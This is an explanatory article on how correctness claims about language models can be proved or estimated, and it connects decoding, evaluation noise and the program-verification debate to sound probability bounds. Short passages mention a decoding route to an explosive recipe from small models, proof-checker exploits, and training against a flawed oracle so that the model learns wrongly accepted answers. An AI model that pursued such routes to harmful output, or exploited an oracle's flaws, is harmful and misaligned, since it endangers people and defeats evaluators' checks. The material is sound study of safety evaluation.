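# Absolute and statistical claims about the correctness of language models

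## What a claim that a language model is correct asserts

A language model is a computer program that takes in a text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots run on such models, and people rely on them for software, research and advice about health or law. So companies, regulators and users claim that a model is correct, reliable or safe to use for some purpose. Claims in nearly the same words can mean very different things. One may be about a single answer, and another about every answer the model could ever give. Some of these claims can be proved, but for others the best evidence anyone can get is a sample of tests.

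An *absolute claim* is proved from stated assumptions and has no sampling error. A *statistical claim* rests on a sample and on a method with a stated chance of error. A language model's answers can vary from one run to the next without ruling out absolute claims about the model.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a single step with a toy vocabulary of four tokens. A customer-service system has received the prompt (the text the user supplies) "refund order please", and its next token can be an instruction to look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The model is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, come from training. It gives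 the four tokens raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, in that order. The program then uses an operation called softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The probabilities are 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating, 0.142 for asking and 0.019 for denying.

A separate piece of software, the decoder, then picks a token. Under greedy decoding, it takes the most probable one. Under sampling, it lays the four probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draws a pseudo-random number and takes the token whose stretch contains that number. For example, a draw of 0.30 gives "look up the order" and a draw of 0.70 gives "escalate".

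Temperature, written *T*, is a setting that changes the probabilities before the draw. The program divides every raw score $z_i$ by *T*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the leading token in the example rises from 0.637 to 0.869. At a temperature of 2, it falls to 0.453, and the probability of denying the request rises from one in fifty to about one in thirteen. The formula is undefined at zero, so software usually implements "temperature 0" as greedy decoding.

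The decoder adds the chosen token to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text until a special token ends the answer. A different draw near the beginning can therefore change everything after it.

### What the probabilities represent

The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. The formula in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) includes the end token as a factor, since an answer must also stop where it does. For a prompt *x* and an answer of *L* tokens, this gives

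$$P(y_1 \dots y_L \mid x) = P(\text{end} \mid x, y_1 \dots y_L)\,\prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the prompt "Is 17 prime?" a model gives the token "Yes" a probability of 0.95. After "Yes" it gives the end token 0.60, and the other 0.40 goes to continuations such as "Yes, 17 is a prime number." The bare answer "Yes" then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. This figure measures how often the model would produce that exact string, not how likely 17 is to be prime. The probability of a string also falls with length, so a hundred tokens at 0.99 each have a combined probability of about 0.37, whether or not what they state is true.

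Adding up the probabilities of all the strings that mean the same thing removes the effect of wording, and in the example it gives at least 0.95 for "yes". But this sum is not the probability that the answer is true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A program that predicts tosses does best by always answering "heads", which is right 60% of the time. If it answered "heads" in only 60% of its runs, it would be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The best predictor therefore puts a probability of 1 on an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. Frequencies in text are also a poor guide to truth. Wagner and Abend imagine a model that reproduces the spread of opinion in a survey of American adults. It would state that the Earth is flat in about a tenth of conversations.

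The probabilities still carry some information about truth. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) put each question to a model many times, had a second model reduce every reply to a short standard answer, and took the share of the most common answer as the first model's confidence. For base models, which are trained only to predict text, confidence matched accuracy well, so about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence were right. Confidence no longer matched accuracy well in models further trained by reinforcement learning to follow instructions, or when a model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Wagner and Abend's account predicts this, since training that rewards the best reply concentrates probability on a single guess. Popular chatbots have had such training. Even when confidence matches accuracy, it does so only on average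 over a set of questions, and it doesn't show which of the answers given with 70% confidence are wrong.

### The four parts of a claim

A claim that a language model is correct has four parts, though speakers seldom state them all. It concerns a model, which means the weights together with the decoding rule, the temperature and the software that runs them. It covers either a set of prompts or a *prompt distribution*, which assigns each prompt a probability of coming up. It relies on an *oracle*, which is a program, a person or another model that marks each complete answer acceptable or unacceptable. And it has a quantifier, which determines whether the claim is about every answer, at least a given share of answers, or one particular answer.

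*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses a notation that fits this form. The result of one test is $A(x, \varepsilon)$, where *x* is the question and ε stands for the random draws used to generate the answer. The result is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose the questions have the form "Is *n* prime?" and the oracle is a program that compares the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer with the result of trial division. We can then make four claims of very different strength.

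| Claim | In symbols |
|---|---|
| This answer to "Is 17 prime?" is right | $A(17, \varepsilon_0) = 1$ |
| Asked "Is 17 prime?", the model is right at least 99% of the time | $P_\varepsilon[A(17, \varepsilon) = 1] \ge 0.99$ |
| Asked about a random whole number from 1 to 1,000,000, the model is right at least 99% of the time | $P_{n,\varepsilon}[A(n, \varepsilon) = 1] \ge 0.99$ |
| The model is right about every whole number from 1 to 1,000,000, on every run | $A(n, \varepsilon) = 1$ for all *n* and ε |

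We can prove that this one answer is correct without knowing anything about the model. If 17 had a divisor other than 1 and itself, it would have one no larger than its square root, about 4.1. None of 2, 3, and 4 divides 17, so 17 is prime and "Yes" is correct, even if the model produced it by luck. The proof does not show whether the model will answer correctly on the next run.

The model's answer distribution determines whether it is right at least 99% of the time about 17. To check, one can ask the model about 17 a thousand times and count the correct answers, or add up the probabilities of the answers that the oracle accepts. The second method takes a single pass through the model if the decoder allows only the tokens "Yes" and "No".

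A claim about the share of prompts a model answers correctly depends heavily on the prompt distribution. If the prompts ask whether each whole number up to a million is prime, a program that always answers "No" is correct on about 92% of them, because only 78,498 of the numbers are prime, but it is wrong about 17 every time. If the prompts ask only about primes, the program scores zero. A model that scores 99% on the full million may still fail on ten thousand numbers, and 17 may be one of them.

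The strongest claim is that the model answers correctly for every number on every run. This is false for a model that samples from its whole vocabulary, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so some draw will produce "No" after "Is 17 prime?", however rarely. With greedy decoding the claim may be true, and since there are only a million prompts, someone could test it by running them all. One wrong answer would refute it, and finding none would prove it by exhaustion, provided that the oracle is sound and the model repeats its answers exactly.

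### Where chance enters

Chance can enter such a claim when the decoder samples the answer, and again when the tester draws the prompt. Wang separates the two with a standard identity for the variance of a test result, the usual measure of its spread:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A] = \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big] + \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big]$$

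The first term on the right comes from differences between answers to the same question, and the second from some questions being harder than others. If a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 50% of the time on the rest, it averages 70%. The total variance is 0.21, of which 0.17 comes from sampling the answers and 0.04 from the questions. A model that gives the same answer every time and gets 70% of the questions right also has a total variance of 0.21, but all of it comes from the questions. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, one scoring 50 and the other 52. Each score has a standard deviation of about 5, so another equally good set of questions could easily reverse the order. Statisticians use such figures to build confidence intervals.

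The remaining uncertainty is of another kind, because it need not involve anything random. A person's date of birth is fixed, but someone who does not know it may still put the chance of 22 March at one in three. That probability describes what the guesser knows. *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software* (Rushby, 2013) uses the usual terms, *aleatory uncertainty* for chance in the world and *epistemic uncertainty* for lack of knowledge about the world. Aleatory uncertainty is why even someone who knows exactly how biased a coin is cannot predict how many heads will come up in 100 tosses. Someone who has just been handed the coin has epistemic uncertainty about its bias, and can reduce it by tossing the coin or finding out how it was made. A greedy model's answer to a prompt that nobody has tried is uncertain only in the epistemic sense, because running the model once would settle it.

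Writers on language models often use "aleatory" more broadly. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), aleatory uncertainty (spelled "aleatoric") also covers questions with several equally valid answers. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the whole division too crude for these systems. Rushby's narrower sense works better for correctness claims, because the oracle determines which answers to a question are correct, and having several involves no chance.

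The criticism still has some force, because what counts as chance depends on what the observer holds fixed. The "random" numbers in a decoder come from a deterministic algorithm, and anyone who knows its starting value, the seed, can in principle replay the whole answer. Answers can vary even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

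The answers varied without any random numbers because a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so the order can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When two tokens are nearly tied, such a difference can swap their ranking. The server is deterministic given all the requests it receives, but it seems random to a user who can't see the other requests. When He rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the new method increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

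*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes the effect as common in practice. In a test for *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one of five batch arrangements changed a greedy answer from the 58th token on. Users of some recent models cannot request greedy decoding at all. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, and the documentation of LiteLLM, a library for calling models, lists any non-default temperature as an error for Claude Fable 5.1. A claim about what "the model" answers is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the software and the conditions under which the model runs, or covers all of them.

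### Random behaviour and proof

We can still prove claims about a model that samples its answers. Without rolling two fair dice, we can work out that they never total 13 and that the chance of a 7 is exactly one in six. The 0.637 in Hydari and Iqbal's example likewise came from arithmetic on the scores. For fixed weights, a fixed prompt and a fixed numerical procedure, the probability that a model's answer passes the oracle is a definite number, and mathematicians can prove things about it, including upper or lower bounds. Some absolute claims can also be proved, because some properties hold on every possible draw. For example, if the decoder sets the probability of every token except "Yes" and "No" to zero, every answer will begin with one of those two words.

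With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible strings of twenty tokens, far too many for anyone to add up the acceptable ones by listing them. Size is also an obstacle for a deterministic model when the prompts are ordinary sentences rather than a million whole numbers. Conventional software has had the same problem for decades. Rushby points out that a bug causes a failure every time the same circumstances recur, but those circumstances arise at random. Engineers therefore quote failure probabilities even for programs that contain no randomness. Whether a claim is absolute or statistical depends on the evidence behind it, and either kind can be made about a deterministic system.

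Even a proof establishes only what its oracle checks. Suppose that a model replies, "Yes, because every odd number is prime." The program that reads the first word accepts this answer, so a proof that the model always passes that program would cover it too, although a teacher would mark it wrong. Rushby argues that software is also correct only relative to its requirements, which may be flawed. He reports that every aircraft incident due to software stemmed from faulty requirements, and none from code that failed to meet them. Engineers therefore distinguish whether a system meets its requirements from whether it is the right system to build. Similarly, how certain a claim about a language model's answers can be is a separate question from whether the oracle in that claim captures what people wanted from the answers.

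## The dispute over whether programs can be proved correct

Computer scientists were proving claims about programs, and disputing the value of those proofs, decades before there were language models to test. *Program verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets a *formal specification*. The specification is fixed beforehand and states, in a mathematical or programming language, which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Alan Turing verified a small program in the late 1940s, as McCarthy (1989) recounts in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, and Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed verification into a general method in the late 1960s.

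Trial division, which served as the oracle for prime numbers in the previous section, needs a way to find remainders. A short program can find the quotient *q* and the remainder *r* of *a* divided by *b*:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Precondition (what must hold at the start) | *a* and *b* are whole numbers, with *a* ≥ 0 and *b* > 0 |
| Program | Set *q* to 0 and *r* to *a*. While *r* ≥ *b*, subtract *b* from *r* and add 1 to *q* |
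| Postcondition (what must hold at the end) | *a* = *qb* + *r*, and 0 ≤ *r* < *b* |

For 17 and 5, *r* goes through 17, 12, 7 and 2, and *q* ends at 3. A proof that the program is right for every pair of numbers uses an *invariant*, a statement that holds before the loop starts and that every pass preserves. Here the invariant is that *a* = *qb* + *r* and *r* ≥ 0. It holds at the start because *a* = 0 × *b* + *a*. A pass changes *q* to *q* + 1 and *r* to *r* − *b*, and (*q* + 1)*b* + (*r* − *b*) still equals *qb* + *r*. The remainder never drops below zero, since the program subtracts *b* only when *r* is at least that large. When the loop stops, *r* is less than *b*, which gives the postcondition, and the loop must stop because *r* falls by at least 1 on each pass. If *b* were 0, the loop would run forever. The proof is still correct because the precondition excludes that case, but it guarantees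 nothing when someone runs the program on inputs that violate the precondition.

Hoare wrote in 1969 that programming is "an exact science" and that all the consequences of running a program could in principle be deduced from its text. *Can Programs Be Verified?*, a University at Buffalo reading list on the dispute, also quotes a more careful claim. Given proofs for the program, the hardware and the compiler (the software that translates a programmer's text into machine instructions), he expected confidence in the results to be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Critics attacked the claim that programming is an exact science, and most of their opponents ended up defending something closer to the more careful claim.

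### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) began *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. They argued that a written proof settles little by itself. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, once announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find the other's mistake. Mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues listen to it, referees read it, and other people restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it without running into trouble.

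They argued that nobody will do this for a verification, because verifications are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof. A person can accept such a proof on faith or reject it, but confidence in it cannot grow the way confidence in a mathematical proof does.

One can accept their account of mathematics and still reject the conclusion. McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, replied that people in the field had expected from the beginning that proofs would be too long and dull for human readers, and had meant computers to check them. A proof checker is a single program that serves for many proofs, so getting it right is worth a lot of human work. On this view, a community still has to scrutinize the checker, but it doesn't have to scrutinize every proof.

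De Millo and colleagues dismissed automatic verifiers, wrongly predicting that they would never report "VERIFIED" for any real-life program. The kernel, or core, of the operating system seL4 now has a proof covering all its functions, according to Lawrence Paulson's *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes machine-checked correctness proofs for production cryptographic code, which AI systems helped complete. Mathematics itself now has proofs that nobody will read through, such as Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

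Proof checkers do have faults. One in Lean, repaired in July, let a malicious program get a false statement accepted as proved (Lean, 2026). In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a mismatch between Lean's compiled code and its logical definitions. But independent researchers reported both faults and the maintainers fixed them. This is much like the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought verification could never have.

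De Millo and colleagues also objected that proofs of small algorithms would not lead to proofs of large systems. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates. The specification of an operating system fills volumes, real specifications change daily, and a verification need not carry over to a program that differs by a single line. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, put the largest verified programs at several hundred lines, compared with the ten million or more planned for the American "Star Wars" missile defence. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, answered that newer languages let programmers divide code into modules, and that programmers who expect to need a proof can write code that is easier to prove correct. Later work has supported Barwise on the code itself. But a proof about the railway's payroll would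 still need a statement of all the pay rates, and could not show that these were the rates the railway meant to pay. De Millo and colleagues argued more generally that because people's requirements are informal and a program is formal, some step between them has to be informal.

### The model and the world

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at Xerox, centred his argument on this gap and opened with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted it because the system was new, tensions were fairly low and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected the rising moon. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers waiting on their runways, and says that the radars "worked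 too well" on this occasion and that they met every specification.

Smith argued that even a flawless proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm. Before writing a program, a designer adopts a model that includes only the parts of the world the designer considers relevant. A program for dosing drugs may include the patient's weight but not their taste in music. The designer then writes both the specification and the program in the model's terms, and the proof compares the two. If the model of the sky omits the moon, the specification and the program will omit it too, and the proof will still succeed. Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to a model, but Smith argued that nobody had a theory of how the model relates to the world.

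A specification can also fail to capture what its author intended, even when the model is adequate. Smith's example is a program that factors a number *C*. The specification requires numbers *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. Someone proves that the program meets it, tries the program on 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. If the author then rules out 1 as a factor, the program may return −1 and −14. Because both proofs are valid, Smith wanted computer scientists to speak of "relative consistency" between a program and a specification, and to drop the word "correctness". He still thought the proofs were useful, mainly because attempting them forces people to spell out the model, and they often find bugs while doing so.

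He also asked whose intention should count. Suppose the public wants peace, and the president takes that to mean a strong defence. The defence department takes it to mean nuclear weapons, whose designers ask for systems to monitor radar signals. Several steps further down, a technician is told to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a particular wire. The program may do exactly what the technician intended and still fail everyone higher in the chain. Anyone in the chain could write a specification, and a mathematician could try to prove that the program meets it. The proof would be equally certain for any of these specifications, but it could not show which one to use.

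McCarthy offered a partial reply, using the example of a program that directs landings at an airport. One specification covers only the program's inputs and outputs. For instance, the program must not clear an aircraft to land until the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. A second specification requires that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio, the pilots' obedience and the absence of aircraft that aren't using the system. Given a mathematical theory of all these, one could prove that a program meeting the first specification also meets the second.

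This makes progress by turning an unstated gap into a list of assumptions that people can inspect, but the gap remains because a theory of how pilots behave is another model. Barwise defended verification but conceded this point. He distinguished the correctness of a program from that of a whole computer system, which requires a model of the system's surroundings and users. He thought that modelling the computer, or even the solar system, was "a piece of cake" by comparison.

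The replies do not refute Smith's main premise, and the disagreement is about how much it reduces the value of a proof. Smith considered a proof "at best added insurance" beyond experience with the program in real use, and thought simulations could not replace that experience because they rest on the same kind of model as proofs. In the aviation record that Rushby reports, faulty requirements caused every software incident and faulty code caused none. This fits Smith's worry, but it also suggests that checking code against a specification had worked well.

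### The program as a physical process

Smith never denied that a program and a specification could be proved consistent. In *Program verification*, Fetzer (1988) called the success of verification as a general and completely reliable way to guarantee what a program will do "not even a theoretical possibility". Barwise quotes a summary of the argument by three of Fetzer's critics. In this summary, the purpose of verification is to guarantee a program's performance by mathematics. Mathematics can do this for an algorithm, an abstract procedure that no machine executes, but not for a program, which a machine executes. People therefore have little to gain and much to lose by pursuing guarantees they cannot have. Fetzer found the summary reasonable, provided that its opening statement described what supporters of verification believed.

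The argument depends on the difference between algorithms and programs. A program running on a machine is a physical process, and people learn how physical processes behave from experience, which never gives the certainty of a deduction. For example, nobody can deduce from a program's text that the processor won't overheat. On this view, offering a proof about such a process is a category mistake because it treats empirical knowledge as if it were mathematics.

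In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) denied that their field aimed at any such guarantee, accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, and called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer replied that he had found the idea in the work of Hoare and of Edsger Dijkstra, another pioneer of the method. The evidence is mixed. Hoare did write that computers are mathematical machines and programs mathematical expressions. But the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out, in a letter that Barwise printed, that Hoare admitted in his next lines that "all the actual evidence is against them". McCarthy came close to the view that Fetzer attacked when he described the goal of verification as eliminating the testing of programs on cases, but in the same draft he listed five ways a verified program can still fail.

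Barwise gave the most useful answer to the charge of a category mistake. He distinguished between a program as an abstract text and a program as a copy of that text in one machine's memory, where it causes things to happen. Proofs of correctness are about the abstract text and a mathematical model of the computer. Like any applied mathematics, they apply to the physical machine to the extent that the model fits it. Barwise called confusing a model with the thing it models the "Fallacy of Identification", and he thought that people on the verification side had sometimes committed it. Fetzer was right that nobody can prove that the model fits the machine, but the same is true of the equations that engineers use, with good reason, for bridges and satellite orbits.

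Computers suit this kind of mathematics because people build them to match a description. If a processor doesn't match its specification, engineers call the processor defective, whereas an astronomer whose model doesn't match a planet has to revise the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, following the philosopher Raymond Turner, describes the difference as whether the description or the thing it describes has to change when the two don't match.

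In *Fetzer* (2019), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin gives a shorter reply to Fetzer, whom he takes to claim that verification is impossible. Ladkin argues that verification compares a program with a specification, and that some specifications are logically true. For example, every program on every machine meets the specification "the machine prints 2 or it does not print 2", and the proof takes one line. People can therefore prove some claims about physical machines without any experience of them. This refutes the claim that verification is impossible, but it is a much weaker objection to what Fetzer wrote, which was that verification could not be *generally applicable*. A specification that every machine meets gives no information about what a particular machine will do. If a specification excludes something that could physically happen, proving that a machine meets it requires assuming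 that the hardware works correctly.

The two sides were closer than their language suggested. Paulson, who had co-signed one of the replies to Fetzer in 1989, wrote in 2025 that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets us abandon testing. Fetzer protested in an online discussion that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Both men praised Avra Cohn's study of what a proof about a piece of hardware does and doesn't establish.

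### What a proved claim depends on

Cohn thought people were overselling the proof of VIPER, a microprocessor. The proof did not reach the lowest level of the design or cover the start-up phase. Paulson's *Program verification is not all-or-nothing* (2025) uses VIPER and seL4 to argue that verification is a matter of degree. Even for a program that sorts a list, correctness involves several claims. The output must contain the same items as the input, and it must be in order. Some users also need tied items to keep their original order, or the program to finish within a fixed time. One can prove the claims about content and order separately, learning something from each proof, and test the timing.

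The seL4 project lists the assumptions behind its proof, including that the boot code and the hardware work correctly. More work could turn some of these assumptions into theorems. An assumption about hardware would always remain, because the proof has to rely on a model of the chip. Engineers can replace that model with a more detailed one, down to particle physics, which is itself a model.

An absolute claim about a program therefore has the form of a conditional. Write *M* for the assumptions about the machine and the tools, *P* for the precondition, *Q* for the postcondition, and *y* for the output on input *x*:

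$$M \text{ and } P(x) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(x, y)$$

The proof makes the conditional certain, but not the assumptions *M*. McCarthy's list of ways to fail shows what *M* has to contain: the machine works, its manual describes it accurately, and both the compiler and the program that checked the proof are correct. The conditional doesn't cover the last item on his list, that the specification may not describe what the customer wanted. If *Q* is the wrong requirement and all the assumptions hold, the program will satisfy *Q* and still not do what the customer wanted.

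The conditional is still very useful to someone with good reason to believe *M*. An engineer who is 99.9% sure of all the assumptions together can be at least 99.9% sure of *Q* for any input that meets the precondition, because *Q* holds whenever the assumptions do. Evidence for *M* comes from testing and long use, so some of the uncertainty that the proof removed about the program remains about the machine. But many programs use the same processor and compiler, and evidence about that processor and compiler applies to all of them.

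A test from April 2026 shows how one part of such a claim can fail while another holds. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. One of their theorems has the precondition that the data take up less than one gigabyte, and its result is that compressing and then decompressing the data gives back exactly the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a blog post, describes how its author had another AI agent attack the code. In about 106 million runs on machine-generated inputs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on, which is part of *M*. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash the program if the file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes. The fault was in the code that reads archive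 files, which nobody had proved anything about.

Smith's factoring problem also applies to lean-zip. The theorem about compressing and decompressing doesn't by itself require the compressed file to be smaller, so two functions that leave the data unchanged would also satisfy it.

### Written programs and trained models

The dispute was about programs that people had written. A language model is also a program in the sense that matters to Fetzer and Barwise, because its weights and decoder define a mathematical function and a physical machine computes it. Fetzer's objection and Barwise's reply therefore both apply to proofs about language models, but the assumptions about the machine need more care. The division program works with whole numbers, so it gives the same result on any working processor. A language model's answer can depend on the order in which the server adds rounded numbers,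 as in Horace He's experiment, so a proof that assumes one order doesn't cover a server that uses another.

Smith's gap between model and world also remains, and the relation between program and model, which he thought logicians understood, becomes a problem too. He assumed that designers write their model of the world into the computer as explicit rules and symbols, so that the program and the specification share their terms. Nobody writes these down for a language model. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well, and terms in a specification, such as refunds or prime numbers, have no labelled counterparts among the weights. The proof about division relied on an invariant, which a programmer can supply because they know why the loop works. Developers have no such explanation to hand for a large set of trained weights.

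De Millo and colleagues described numerical algorithms that engineers used to build aircraft and drill oil wells, although the algorithms worked "for no reason that anyone knows" and nobody could state the conditions their inputs had to meet. One of them, Reverse Cuthill–McKee, did far better than its predecessor in tests and in production for years before anyone proved that it was better. Trained models are in a similar position on a much larger scale. People trust them, to the extent that they do, because of how they have performed, and the lack of a proof today doesn't show that no proof exists.

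The objection about scale is stronger for trained models than it was for written programs. Barwise could answer it by pointing to modules and to programmers who write with a proof in mind, but training doesn't produce modules with their own specifications. Further training can also change weights throughout the model, and a proof that relied on the old values doesn't apply to the new ones. The complaint that nobody will read the proofs matters less, because nobody can read the weights either, and a machine would have to check any proof about them.

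De Millo and colleagues also said that proving a program agrees with its specification is worth something only if people derived the two independently, a condition their opponents discussed less. Developers break this condition when they train a model against an oracle and then use the same oracle to judge it. If the oracle wrongly accepts some answers, training will tend to make the model produce those answers, and a proof that the model satisfies the oracle would be valid without revealing the mistake.

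None of these difficulties affects the ordinary code around the weights, which people write and can verify like any other program. For example, a proof that the decoder allows only "Yes" or "No" holds whatever the weights are. Proving that the model outputs "Yes" only when the number is prime requires reasoning about the weights.

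## What can be proved about a trained language model

Absolute correctness seems impossible for any language model that samples its answers, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Every possible answer, including every wrong one, therefore has some chance of appearing. If wrong answers come up once in a million tries on average, the probability of getting at least one in a million tries is about 63%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) more cautiously describes the probability of a harmful answer as "rarely exactly zero".

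The caution is justified, because the argument needs more than the softmax formula, and any of its other conditions can fail. The computer has to evaluate the formula exactly, the decoder has to sample from the whole vocabulary, and the oracle has to reject at least one answer the decoder can produce.

### When a wrong answer has probability zero

Rounding alone can invalidate the argument. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so a token whose raw score is 105 below the leading token's gets a probability of exactly zero. Rounding is not a reliable safeguard, however, because it also removes improbable tokens that lead to right answers.

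Under greedy decoding, one answer to a given prompt has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0. If the arithmetic repeats exactly, the model is therefore always right or always wrong on that prompt. Removing the randomness makes it possible for a model to be correct on every run, but doesn't guarantee it.

Many decoders discard improbable tokens before sampling. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-*p* sampling keeps the fewest tokens, starting from the most probable, whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The decoder sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and scales up the remaining ones so that they add up to 1. Suppose that after the prompt "Is 17 prime?" a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90, "No" 0.06 and all other tokens together 0.04. With *p* at 0.9, the decoder keeps only "Yes", so the answer cannot begin with "No". With *p* at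 0.95, it keeps both words, and the probability of "No" rises from 0.06 to 0.0625.

Discarding improbable tokens removes wrong answers only when they are improbable. If the model gave "No" the highest probability, the same rule could make the wrong answer certain. A wrong answer can also begin with a token that the rule keeps. When Nazeri and colleagues asked small models for the ingredients of an explosive, they found that the token "IAA" had a low probability but was consistently among the ten most probable. Once the decoder had picked it, the model went on to give a harmful answer.

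A decoder can also enforce a *grammar*, a set of rules for which strings are well formed. At each step, it gives zero probability to any token that cannot lead to a well-formed answer. For example, a refund system may have to output an order number followed by "approve" or "deny". With the right grammar, every finished answer has that form, whatever the model's weights are, although a length limit may cut an answer off before it is finished. The grammar does not ensure that the model approves the right refunds.

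Grammars can exclude some wrong content if people can list the acceptable content beforehand. A grammar that allows only the order numbers in the customer's account stops the model from inventing an order number, but the model can still choose the wrong one. To exclude every wrong answer about primes, the decoder would have to compute which numbers are prime, which would make the model unnecessary for these questions.

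The remaining condition concerns the oracle. If the oracle accepts any answer of at most 500 tokens, a decoder that stops after 500 tokens satisfies it on every run, even when sampling from the whole vocabulary. In general, a model satisfies an oracle on every run of a prompt exactly when its decoder gives probability zero to every answer the oracle rejects. When the oracle judges content, unrestricted sampling normally gives some rejected answers a positive probability, and in those cases the original argument holds.

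### Enclosing a probability between two proved limits

A wrong answer is possible whether its chance is 6% or one in 10³⁰, so people usually need to know how large the chance is. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, present a program that computes *sound bounds* on the probability of an acceptable answer. A sound bound is a limit that someone has proved can never be on the wrong side of the true value. The probability in question is

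$$P = \sum_{s} \mu(s)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the oracle accepts } s]$$

where μ(*s*) is the probability of the complete answer *s*, and the last factor is 1 if the oracle accepts *s* and 0 if it does not. The sum has far too many terms to compute in full, so the program looks for the largest ones first.

The method builds a *token trie*, a tree that starts from the empty answer and branches for each possible next token. Each point in the tree is the beginning of an answer, and its probability is the product of the token probabilities along the path to it. The tips of the tree form the *frontier*. Some are complete answers that the oracle has accepted, some are complete answers it has rejected, and the rest are unresolved. The lower bound is the total probability of the accepted tips. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the rejected tips, which treats everything unresolved as acceptable.

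At each step the program picks the unresolved tip with the highest probability. If the tip is a complete answer, the oracle judges it. Otherwise the program runs the model once (a forward pass) to get the probability of each possible next token, and adds a new tip for each. It stops when no unresolved tip has a probability above ε, a *tolerance* chosen by the user.

When asked "Is 17 prime?", the model has a 0.90 probability of starting its answer with "Yes" and a 0.06 probability of starting with "No". Suppose it stops after "Yes" with probability 0.95 and after "No" with probability 0.90. The oracle checks the whole answer, so it can reject "Yes, because every odd number is prime." The tolerance is 0.05.

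| Step | Tip | Its probability | What happens | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty answer | 1 | Forward pass: "Yes" 0.90, "No" 0.06, other tokens 0.04 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "Yes" | 0.90 | Forward pass: answer ends 0.855, answer continues 0.045 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | "Yes", ended | 0.855 | The oracle accepts | 0.855 to 1 |
| 4 | "No" | 0.06 | Forward pass: answer ends 0.054, answer continues 0.006 | 0.855 to 1 |
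| 5 | "No", ended | 0.054 | The oracle rejects | 0.855 to 0.946 |

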